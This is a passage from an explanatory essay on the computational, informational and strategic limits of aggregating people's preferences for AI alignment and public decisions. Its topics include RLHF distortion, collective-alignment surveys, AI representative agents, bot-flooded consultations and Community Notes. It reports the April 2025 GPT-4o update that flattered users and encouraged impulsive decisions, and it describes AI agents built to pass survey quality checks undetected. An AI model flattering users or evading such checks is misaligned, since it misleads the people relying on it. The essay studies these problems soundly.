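Oskar Lange had already replied in 1936 that nobody needs to solve the equations directly. A planning board could announce prices and tell managers to minimise costs and expand production until the cost of one more unit equals its price. The board would then raise the price of anything that ran short and lower that of anything that piled up. In an essay published in 1967, he added that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second.

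Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, worked out a more detailed scheme in 1993. They value each product by the labour needed to make it, including the labour in its inputs. A program starts with a rough estimate for every product, recalculates each one from the latest estimates for its inputs, and repeats this until the estimates barely change. The work is manageable because most products have few direct inputs. With ten million products and 100 direct inputs each, one round takes about a billion multiplications, or about a second on one processor core. A few dozen rounds would usually be enough.

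Calculating the cost of known production methods is easier than finding the best plan. If planners can vary every quantity smoothly and all the relationships are linear, the best plan can also be found quickly. But yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a railway, make planning NP-hard in general. Markets do not solve NP-hard problems either, since the people and companies in them also have limited computing power, so both planners and markets have to settle for solutions that are good enough.

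Hayek's better-known argument, from a 1945 essay, is that the knowledge a planner needs is never in one place, so even a planner with a perfect computer would lack the numbers to put into the equations. For example, a shipper knows which vessel is about to leave half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world economise on it without having to know why it is scarce.

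Cockshott and Cottrell answer that networked computers can collect data on stocks and production from every workplace. This addresses recorded knowledge, but it is less convincing for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as a manager's hunch about an untried method, or that does not exist yet, such as how much people would want a product they have never seen. AI systems that talk with millions of people could gather far more than a statistical office could in 1945. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often construct their preferences from their values and reasons when they face a choice, so there may be no complete set of preferences to collect beforehand.

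### Finding the aggregate and optimising the world

Computing Harsanyi's sum is a small part of the central planner's task. If everyone's utilities were known on a common scale, a program running on one core could score one outcome for eight billion people in about 16 seconds, using eight billion multiplications and about as many additions. The difficult part is searching through all the ways of running the world economy and predicting the outcome of each.

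That search would be just as hard if everyone on Earth had identical preferences and there were nothing to aggregate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support their claim with results on planning under uncertainty that hold even for a planner with a single goal. Some versions of this planning problem are PSPACE-complete, which makes them at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder. Others are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, however long it runs.

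The two tasks overlap when people vote on complete policies, because finding the winner can then itself be NP-hard. But a developer can use an aggregate for much smaller decisions that don't require planning the world economy, such as which of two chatbot responses to prefer or which of ten principles to adopt.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves propose working on this smaller scale, with many AI systems that each follow norms suited to their role, as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road. This takes less computing, because a system that checks a limited set of constraints does not have to infer and weigh everyone's preferences. They would prefer that people negotiate these norms rather than add up their preferences, and they want norms that nobody could reasonably reject. But a negotiation among millions of people still has to turn many inputs into one result, and it may need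 some form of voting when people cannot agree.

Even a vote on a single norm faces Hayek's problem on a small scale. A country could vote on Mises's railway in a day, but the ballots would record only what voters knew about the railway and could express on the form.

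## What people's inputs leave out

A longer form would record more, but each extra question would take more of every participant's time. A person can build a ranking by comparing two alternatives at a time. Each comparison has two possible answers, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k rankings. There are m! (m × (m − 1) × … × 1) possible rankings of m alternatives, so the person needs at least log₂(m!) comparisons, which grows roughly as m × log m.

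| Alternatives | Comparisons per person, at least | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 525 | 1.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 24 hours |

Ten seconds is optimistic if the alternatives are chatbot responses of several paragraphs. Even at that speed, ranking 1,000 alternatives would take each participant about 24 hours, and 100 million participants would spend a combined 270,000 years or so. One processor core needs only 14 hours to process all 100 million rankings.

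Some voting rules need much less than a full ranking. *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) works out how many bits voters must send in the worst case to determine the winner. Plurality needs the fewest because each voter sends one name, which takes about 10 bits if there are 1,000 alternatives.

Instant-runoff also requires little information from voters if the organiser asks in stages. Everyone first names a favourite, and after each elimination only the supporters of the eliminated alternative name another. When k alternatives remain, the weakest has at most 1/k of the votes, so even with 1,000 alternatives voters send at most seven names each on average. Borda, Copeland and ranked pairs require the most information of the rules on the list. They need on the order of m × log m bits from each voter, so in the worst case no sequence of questions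 saves much compared with asking for full rankings.

Counting bits understates the voter's effort, though. A voter can report a favourite among 1,000 alternatives in 10 bits, but finding it takes 999 comparisons, or nearly three hours at about 10 seconds each.

An organiser who accepts a small error can divide the work among participants. About 36 million comparisons of random pairs would be enough to estimate each alternative's average win rate, and so its Borda score, to within one percentage point, with a 0.1% risk of a larger error. A million people could make these comparisons in six minutes each. RLHF divides the work in much the same way, but this leaves the developer with only a few answers from each person and no direct record of how much the outcome mattered to them.

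### How much each person cares

Suppose 100 participants choose between A and B, and each alternative is worth between 0 and 1 to each of them.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 55 participants | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Each of 45 participants | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 72.5 |

A wins by 55 votes to 45, although B is worth more than twice as much to the voters in total. If the 55 who chose A felt strongly and the 45 who chose B hardly cared, the ballots would be the same as before, but A would be the better choice. No rule that uses only these ballots can choose correctly in both cases.

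Distortion measures this kind of loss. For a given rule, it is the largest possible value of

average utility of the best alternative / average utility of the rule's choice.

If each person's values for A and B must add up to 1, majority rule has a distortion of 3. In the worst case, just over half the voters slightly prefer A but value both at about 0.5, and the rest value only B. A then wins with an average value of about 0.25, against about 0.75 for B.

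With more alternatives, the classical results are much worse. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, report that plurality's distortion grows as the square of the number of alternatives, which is the best any deterministic rule can achieve. Borda and Copeland have unbounded distortion, even though most theorists prefer them to plurality.

These results assume that someone who barely prefers A always picks A. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume instead that each person chooses by the formula RLHF uses, with β(u(x) − u(y)) in place of the difference in scores, where u(x) and u(y) are that person's utilities for the two alternatives and β measures how closely people's answers follow their utilities. If β is 5 in the example above, the 55 participants pick A only 62% of the time, because they care little, while the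 other 45 pick B more than 99% of the time. B then gets about 65% of the choices and wins. When mild preferences produce inconsistent answers, the totals contain some information about intensity.

Pairwise comparisons cannot fully record how much people care, because nobody can pick a response more than 100% of the time. Suppose 20% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. If β, which sets how consistently people pick the response they value more, is 5, the special response wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so do all the others. If every pair splits evenly, nobody can tell from the totals which response is special.

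Gölz and colleagues use a case like this to prove that when each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

if there are many alternatives. For β = 5 this is about 2.5, and it holds even with infinitely many comparisons. If each person makes several comparisons, a method could look for patterns in which answers go together. However, the same bound applies to any method that gives little weight to an alternative that loses every head-to-head contest, and Borda is one of these methods.

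The choice of rule still matters, as the figures for β = 5 show. The maximal lotteries rule chooses an option at random, using the set of probabilities that no other set beats on average in head-to-head contests.

| Rule | Distortion when β = 5 |
|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | 2.5 |
| Borda, Copeland | at most 5.1 |
| Plurality with at least 150 alternatives | at least about 73 |

Alipour and Goyal give the bounds for Borda, Copeland and plurality. The Borda and Copeland bounds hold for any number of alternatives. Plurality does badly because it uses only first choices, so similar alternatives split their supporters' votes.

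RLHF can do worse than Borda because it penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Suppose 97% of people value response X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while the other 3% value Y at 1 and the rest at 0. The average value of X is 0.194, and that of Y is 0.03. If nearly all the comparisons pit X or Y against Z, then with β at 5, Y wins 3.6% of its comparisons with Z and X wins 3.2% of its own, so the reward model scores Y above X. This would do no harm if the chatbot could learn to write Z. But if it hardly ever wrote Z before, the penalty may largely limit it to X and Y, and training then favours Y, even though its average value is less than a sixth of X's.

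Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with β. They also show that Nash learning from human feedback, which adapts maximal lotteries to AI training, keeps distortion within the lowest bound any rule can guarantee. Developers could therefore avoid some of RLHF's losses by changing the rule, without collecting more feedback, but no rule would remove the rest.

The theory also treats hesitation as a sign that someone cares little, but people may hesitate because a question confuses them, or answer firmly out of habit.

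### Asking a thousand people in depth

Some organisers have asked fewer people for much more detail. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each and explained the ranking. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, so 20 rankings contain at most 92 bits, about as much data as 13 typed characters. Most of the information people gave OpenAI was therefore in their explanations and other answers.

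OpenAI compared these views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, by having a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The survey left out people who could not read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. Participants also judged each behaviour in isolation, so they could favour allowing erotica without considering children's safety. Surveying a thousand times as many people would not have fixed this, because the questions did not include the trade-off.

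The survey also asked people to rate criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, which records how much they care as well as what they prefer. The results, released in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), cover 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, some of which came from the participants.

Aggregation can discard intensity even when people's inputs record it. The full version of CoVal weights each criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then scores a response by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets. If half the raters give a criterion 10 and half give it −10, its weight is zero, the same as if nobody cared about it.

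Hitzig and colleagues then tested the scores on new responses with 982 people. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, getting about 75% of pairs right. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a single score per response cannot match the preferences of people who disagree.

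We the People asked participants for even more input. Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, and the Napolitan Institute, a US public-opinion organisation, ran the project in September 2025 to ask Americans what freedom and equality meant to them. *Visualizing "We the People"* (2026) describes how participants answered in their own words, explored an AI-made map of each other's opinions and rated AI-written statements of what the group seemed to agree on.

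Scott Rasmussen, founder of the Napolitan Institute, writes in Townhall's *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* that 2,409 people took part, with at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts. A statement needed approval from the representatives of two thirds of the districts to enter the final declaration. The Napolitan Institute (2025) reports that the conversation took 2,700 hours and produced more than 1.6 million words, or about 67 minutes and 660 words per person.

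### What kept these exercises to thousands of people

Computing was not the main obstacle. Jigsaw's guide for organisers says that its software can analyse a finished conversation within minutes, and advises them to decide whom to invite and how long the conversation should last based on their budget and goals. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a small-scale process for writing AI guidelines in which each run took two weeks and cost about $10,000.

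Suppose 100 million people took part in a conversation like We the People. They would spend 112 million hours and write 66 billion words. At $15 an hour, paying them would cost about $1.7 billion. If a language model could read a million words for a dollar, reading everything once would cost $66,000. Reading it all a hundred times would cost less than 1% of the participants' pay.

Surveys can reach many people quickly when participants are unpaid and software asks the questions. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews an AI conducted with users of Claude, the company's chatbot. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* gives the total as 80,508 people in 159 countries over seven days. But because they all used Claude, we can learn little from their answers about people who avoid AI.

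Staff time is another limit. In one method OpenAI tried, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes to the Model Spec. The researcher inferred that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI says the researcher-led method will not work well as the number of participants grows.

Computing does play a part during a conversation. No participant can read everyone else's answers, so the platform has to give each of them an overview that is fair to all the ideas and people involved. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) argues that doing this well raises its own computational problems. Somebody must also decide what counts as a fair overview, and faster computers cannot make that decision.

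### Thumbs-up from ChatGPT's users

A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect feedback at almost no cost, but it may measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that led the model to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably made the flattery worse, though OpenAI did not isolate its effect.

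A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer when they read it, not whether the advice turned out well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Collecting more ratings does not reveal preferences that the ratings leave out. Suppose users approve of 80% of flattering answers and 70% of honest ones, but would prefer the honest ones a month later. A million ratings of each kind of answer would measure both percentages to within about 0.2 points, but a model trained on them would still flatter users because the ratings don't include the later preference.

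OpenAI's other checks had the same weakness. A small group of users tried the update before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers noticed something that the ratings did not show, and said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company relied on the users' reactions and released the update anyway.

### AI representatives

Computing power might make up for some of the missing input. An AI agent could interview a person briefly and then speak for them in many discussions they have no time to attend. *Habermolt* argues that human attention limits how many people can take part in a discussion, even when AI mediates it.

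*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 746 Americans. Each took part in three processes for dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without a debate.

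People rated their satisfaction with speaking for themselves at 7.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, with being represented at 6.9 and with the single AI at 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire after each process. The figure was about 58% when participants compared the three processes at the end, and 40% in ratings during the discussions.

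Satisfaction is also an indirect measure of whether the agents conveyed what people wanted. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but some felt they had lost control, and one said the agent "was steamrolled". People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke for themselves and 13.9 when agents spoke for them. An agent works from an earlier interview, which cannot show how the debate would have changed the person's mind.

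In a separate experiment, the researchers ran 5,947 debates among agents representing simulated people. They measured each person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted. For example, if someone wants a 40/30/20/10 split and the group chooses 25/25/25/25, the two budgets differ on 20% of the money, so the match is 80%.

Agents had more influence if they spoke later or if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferred numbers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on the four other models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less. Two people with the same views could therefore affect the outcome differently because one gave better instructions or had a different model, and nobody could tell this from the final budget.

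The agents also agreed too easily. In 1,000 earlier debates about rules for groups of AI agents, the agents always agreed by the first point at which the discussion could end. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another. Anthis and colleagues also cite earlier research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's views as they debated. An agent with only a short interview to work from must guess the rest of the person's opinions. More computing power lets it make more guesses, but only the person can confirm whether they are right.

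Computing could become a constraint if everyone's agent joined one discussion. Suppose a million agents each write 50 words per round and read everything the others write. Together they would read 50 trillion words per round, which would cost $50 million at a dollar per million words. If they were split into groups of five, they would read 200 million words per round for about $200. Anthis and colleagues suggest small committees whose proposals go to other committees for revision, but they have not tested how this affects representation.

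### What a summary drops

An AI system that has to act on people's views usually needs a shorter version of them, however they were collected. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck argues that every automated summary determines which views an institution sees and which disappear. She writes that AI has made it cheap for governments to collect public comments, so the harder question now is whether they can listen well.

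Summaries are most likely to leave out the views of small groups. In We the People, a view that 1% of participants held would have had about 24 supporters, who together would have written around 16,000 words. In a 1,000-word summary that gave every view its proportional share, their view would get ten words. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) notes that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views, so a real summary may give it even less space.

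Asking participants whether they feel represented may not reveal that a summary left out a minority's view. The Napolitan Institute reports that 94% of participants in We the People felt represented, but the other 6% is about 145 people. If most of them shared an unpopular view, the summary could have left it out and still received the same approval.

Readers can see such losses in CoVal because OpenAI released the criteria in both long and short versions. The short version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the dominant views among participants. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version includes neither request, so a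 developer who used only that version would not know that participants disagreed about whether to discuss religion.

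## Strategic and fake input, and the case of Community Notes

Even honest answers from real people leave a lot out. Some participants also give false answers to get a better result, and others are fake identities.

### Why changing the rule does not stop misreporting

Suppose three people use the Borda count to choose among four chatbot responses. Two of them rank the responses B, A, C, D, and the third ranks them A, B, C, D. B wins by 8 points to 7. But if the third person reports A, C, D, B instead, B falls to 6 points and A wins with 7, although both of the others prefer B. If those two retaliate by reporting B, C, D, A, then B and C tie on 6 points, and the group may end up with C, which all three people honestly rank third.

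Almost every rule that doesn't use chance has the same problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three alternatives can win under such a rule and voters may hold any ranking, then either one fixed voter always gets their way or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.

The earlier example with 100 participants shows how this happens under each of the five rules. In the table, supporters of B report C, B, A instead of B, C, A, and supporters of A report A, C, B instead of A, B, C.

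| Rule | Honest winner | Who misreports | How many are enough | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | Supporters of B | 16 | C |
| Instant-runoff | A | Supporters of B | 6 | C |
| Borda | B | Supporters of A | 6 | A |
| Schulze, Kemeny | A | Supporters of B | 16 | C |

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests replacing the Borda-like averaging in RLHF with rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. The table is consistent with this advice, since manipulating Schulze or Kemeny takes 16 false ballots and manipulating Borda takes 6, but it is weak evidence because it covers a single example.

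Voters have no reason to lie in a majority vote between two alternatives. They also have no reason to lie if one ballot is drawn at random and that voter's favourite wins, but then a view held by 1% of people has a 1% chance of being chosen for everyone.

Computational hardness could even be useful here if it stopped people from working out how to gain by lying about their preferences. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that under instant-runoff voting, it is NP-hard for a voter to work out whether they can cast a ballot that elects a given alternative, even if they know how everyone else voted. But this is another worst-case result that depends on there being many alternatives. With ten, a program can try all 3.6 million possible ballots.

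### One voter, a group and a program

A single lie rarely changes the result of a large vote. If 100 million people choose between two alternatives by tossing coins, the chance of a tie, which one more ballot would break, is about 1 in 12,500. If each person instead has a 51% chance of choosing the first alternative, the chance of a tie is less than 1 in 10^8,000.

Groups can change the result by misreporting, but large ones are hard to organise. If 100 million people voted in the proportions of the example above, more than five million supporters of A would have to misreport to change the Borda winner. Somebody would have to tell them how, and the other side would probably hear about it. Just over 2.5 million fake voters who report A, C, B would have the same effect, and one person with a program could create them if the vote's organiser didn't check who was voting.

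Something similar happened to a 2023 UK government consultation on smoking and youth vaping. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore found that bots had sent 76% of the responses. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), which details their study, the health department attributed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to bots. Nearly all of these answered only three multiple-choice questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. These opposing responses would have made up a large majority even if every other respondent had supported the restrictions.

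The department excluded these responses. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* gives the total as nearly 28,000. Maani and Gilmore could not verify the department's classification or find out who was responsible. The responses were probably easy to spot because they were so alike.

### How many survey answers come from AI

Language models can produce much more convincing answers. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard quality checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the survey platform Prolific, reply that Westwood overstates the danger and conflates different risks.

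Westwood's experiment showed what an AI respondent can do but didn't measure how common AI respondents are. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues set out to estimate this in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026). They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who answered in person, then kept the five that caught many agents but hardly any people. On seven survey platforms, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted their answers.

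The suspicious answers also changed a result. Respondents on the worst platform rated the use of AI to fill in surveys as much more acceptable than the people tested in person did. Once Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a test, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) reports much less AI use. The study compared survey workers' ChatGPT histories with 712,930 of their submissions to one platform and found AI help in about 1%, with no detectable increase over more than three years. But the workers had agreed to share their histories, which somebody who runs hundreds of fake accounts is unlikely to do. The platform also paid for nearly all the AI-assisted submissions, even when a study had banned AI, so it had little power to deter cheating.

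Detection may not be enough if somebody wants to change a policy rather than earn a fee. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. It evaded every test it tried but cost $6.23 per survey, while the survey paid only $1. At that price, 90,835 false answers would cost about $566,000, which an industry might pay to avoid a ban. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing bogus respondents generally improves a poll, but that no single method reliably solves the problem.

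### Raters who want to steer a chatbot

Real people who rate a chatbot's responses may also try to influence it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses two versions of RLHF designed for raters who disagree, and proves that raters can gain by misreporting under both. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can reduce the average benefit under one version from close to the maximum to almost nothing.

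A training method can make honesty every rater's best choice, but the worst-case loss from doing so grows with the number of raters. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that such a method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two outcomes. That rater may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two outcomes may both be nearly worthless. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit, which is 0.1% for 1,000 raters.

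They get around this by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the system's behaviour independently. Their method estimates each rater's weights for the features and uses the median weight, with an allowance for uncertainty. In the earlier Moral Machine example, 60% of voters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2, so the average is −0.2. If the 40% exaggerate and report −20, the average falls to −7.4, but the median stays at 1.

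Medians are easy to compute for millions of people. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that raters gain little by lying under their method if the data cover enough of the system's possible behaviour. But the method resists exaggeration by ignoring some of the information about how much people care, so the median would stay at 1 even if the 40% really did care 20 times as much as everyone else.

### Changing what people value

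All these defences assume that people's values are fixed and that the only danger is that people will misreport them. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that somebody who wants to steer an AI system could instead change people's values or change whose values the system collects. A rule under which nobody gains by lying would not help, because every input could be sincere.

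In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI system that will follow the values of everyone alive, while another country invests in weapons. If the second country kills the population of the first, the AI system will follow the second country's values. Baum adds that genocide has already had a similar effect by reducing the population share of Indigenous peoples, who tend to value nature and future generations more than other populations do.

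Other methods are less violent. A government can spread propaganda, and designers can ask loaded questions or pick whichever defensible aggregation rule gives the result they want. If AI systems count as participants, their owner could outvote everyone else by copying them.

Teachers and campaigners openly try to change people's values, so not every such attempt is wrong. Baum therefore thinks designers need a standard for telling acceptable influence from unacceptable. They cannot take this standard from society's aggregate values, because the aggregate depends on which influences they allow. He also suggests they could use another ethical framework instead of aggregating values.

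Elections face the same problem, and democracies limit it with laws against violence and fraud. Baum accepts such laws as one possible standard, but they offer little protection where the government itself does the manipulating. An AI system could also draw on the values of people in many countries with different laws.

### How Community Notes combines ratings

Community Notes is a fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). Software then selects which notes everyone sees. X publishes the code and the ratings, so researchers can measure how computational, informational and strategic limits affect a system already in use.

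A simple majority of ratings would let the larger political camp decide. X instead uses a model that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give its prediction of how rater u will rate note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

The global term μ reflects the general level of all ratings, and the rater term i_u is higher for people who tend to rate notes as helpful. The viewpoint terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale. If both are on the same side, the product of f_u and f_n is positive and the predicted rating rises. The note term i_n is the support for the note that the other terms do not explain. X shows a note to everyone only if i_n reaches about 0.40.

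The program estimates all the terms, including those for each rater's viewpoint, from the ratings alone. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large terms. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, report that the penalty on the note term is five times that on the viewpoint terms (0.15 against 0.03). The program therefore attributes support for a note to a shared viewpoint where it can.

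Suppose raters have viewpoints of 0.5 or −0.5, and the global and rater terms add up to 0.2 for everyone. With these penalties applied to each rating, three notes would score as follows:

| Ratings | Share "helpful" | Note term |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side rates the note, and all say "helpful" | 100% | 0.33 |
| Equal numbers from each side; one side all "helpful", the other all "not helpful" | 50% | 0.26 |
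| Equal numbers from each side; 80% of each say "helpful" and the rest "not helpful" | 80% | 0.52 |

The first note has unanimous support but stays hidden. Its ratings are 0.8 above the baseline of 0.2, and the program attributes 0.42 of this to shared viewpoints, 0.33 to the note and 0.05 to error. A thousand more "helpful" ratings from the same side would still leave the note below the 0.40 threshold. The third note has a smaller share of "helpful" ratings but passes easily, because a shared viewpoint cannot explain support from both sides.

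### Computing is easy, but ratings are scarce

Selvam and colleagues ran the model on all 126.9 million ratings that X had released by January 2025. Their experiments took at most 100 hours in total on a single machine with 40 processor cores. X's program starts with rough values and improves them step by step until they barely change. It does not need to find the best possible fit to a table with missing entries, a problem that Gillis and Glineur proved in 2011 is NP-hard in general.

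Information is much scarcer. Of the 1.85 million notes in the same data, 7.9% had the status "helpful", 4.0% had "not helpful", and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. A note can also stay in this last group after many ratings if its score lies between the thresholds for "helpful" and "not helpful". *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower threshold as −0.05.

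Notes are less effective when they appear late because misleading posts spread quickly. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which notes attached within 12 hours roughly halved reposts, while those attached after about 48 hours reduced them by less than 10%. A note's "helpful" status can also be temporary. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost it, partly because people who disagreed with the note's author rated the note down once it was visible.

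A better model can make up for some of the missing ratings. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that after adjusting for viewpoints, X's model gives all raters equal influence on a note's score. They propose giving more influence to raters whose past ratings more closely match the estimated quality of notes. On popular notes, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy, and simulated groups of coordinated raters changed its scores much less.

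### Rewards for agreeing

X also tries to judge how reliable its contributors are, which can lead them to hide their real opinions. Since September 2022, a contributor's score has gone up when their rating matches a note's final status and down when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes, so someone who expects to be in the minority has a reason to rate with the majority.

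Alimohammadi and colleagues found signs that contributors did so. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change. Among 1,202 people who were active before and after it, the correlation between ratings and shared viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53. This could mean that rating became less partisan, which X would welcome, but they also found that controversial posts received relatively fewer notes. Other events may have contributed too, including Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022.

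Goyal and colleagues' proposal could create a similar incentive, because a rater's influence would depend on how well their ratings fit an estimate based on everyone's ratings. Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more weight to people whose ratings are predictable after the model accounts for their viewpoint, even if they usually disagree with the majority.

### Open data and manipulation

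Coordinated groups are a more direct threat. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, found in simulations that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold for display. This figure is for the core model alone, without X's other safeguards, which include checks for accounts that rate in suspiciously similar ways. X added a new safeguard in response to the study.

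Publishing the data and code lets outsiders check X's decisions. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the published algorithm for *Request a Note*, and 99.7% of their results matched the statuses X had given the notes. The published data and code also helped Selvam and colleagues find the weakness and test it without touching the live system. But anyone who wants to exploit the weakness can use the same data and code, and X's 48-hour delay in releasing ratings is only a partial obstacle.

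Survey organisers can use secrecy to deal with a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues' tests caught every agent whose designer had not seen the tests, so they advise researchers to keep changing them. A secret aggregation rule would also be harder to manipulate, but the public would have to trust whoever ran it.

Random selection can protect a system without keeping its scoring rule secret. X's new safeguard recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested. If the result differs too much from the ordinary score, the note stays hidden. X has published the code for this as well, but knowing the code does not let a group choose whom X asks. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if a system sampled 1% of its users, manipulating a note would take about 100 times as many accounts.

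### Proving that participants are people

Random selection works only if it is hard to add fake people to the list. If half the accounts on a list belong to one organisation, about half of a random sample will too. X requires contributors to verify a phone number, but people can buy extra numbers cheaply. Selvam and colleagues note that stricter identity checks would make manipulation more expensive but would also exclude some legitimate contributors.

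A stronger defence is proof of personhood, a credential that shows an account belongs to a real person with no other account in the system. An issuer could base it on a government document or a scan of the person's iris. This would stop one organisation from inventing millions of participants, but hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, and others would refuse an iris scan.

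These systems could seriously harm privacy, because participants reveal their values. X publishes ratings under pseudonyms, and anyone who runs the published model can estimate each rater's position on the viewpoint scale. Anyone who connected the pseudonyms to verified identities would have a list of named people and their likely politics, which an authoritarian government could use to find its opponents.

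Cryptography can reduce this risk. With a blind signature, for example, the issuer checks that someone is a real person and signs a credential without seeing its contents. The person can use the credential to take part, and the issuer can't tell which account is theirs. But the issuer still needs a record of who has already received a credential, or people could collect several. That record may contain sensitive data such as iris scans, and people can't change their irises if the scans leak.

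Proof of personhood also cannot show who wrote an answer. The survey workers in Guntuku's study were real people, but some let ChatGPT answer for them. People might also sell their credentials or lend them to a campaign.

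## Why outcomes should be checkable, and whether hard rules can be checked

Even if every participant is a real person who answers honestly, participants may not trust whoever counts the answers. In the earlier example, Kemeny's rule elects A although 60 of the 100 participants prefer C. Those 60 have good reason to accept A only if they can check that the rule gives this result. Otherwise, they cannot tell an honest count from a rigged one. This is the main argument for simple rules, since anybody who can count can check a plurality vote.

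### The German voting computers

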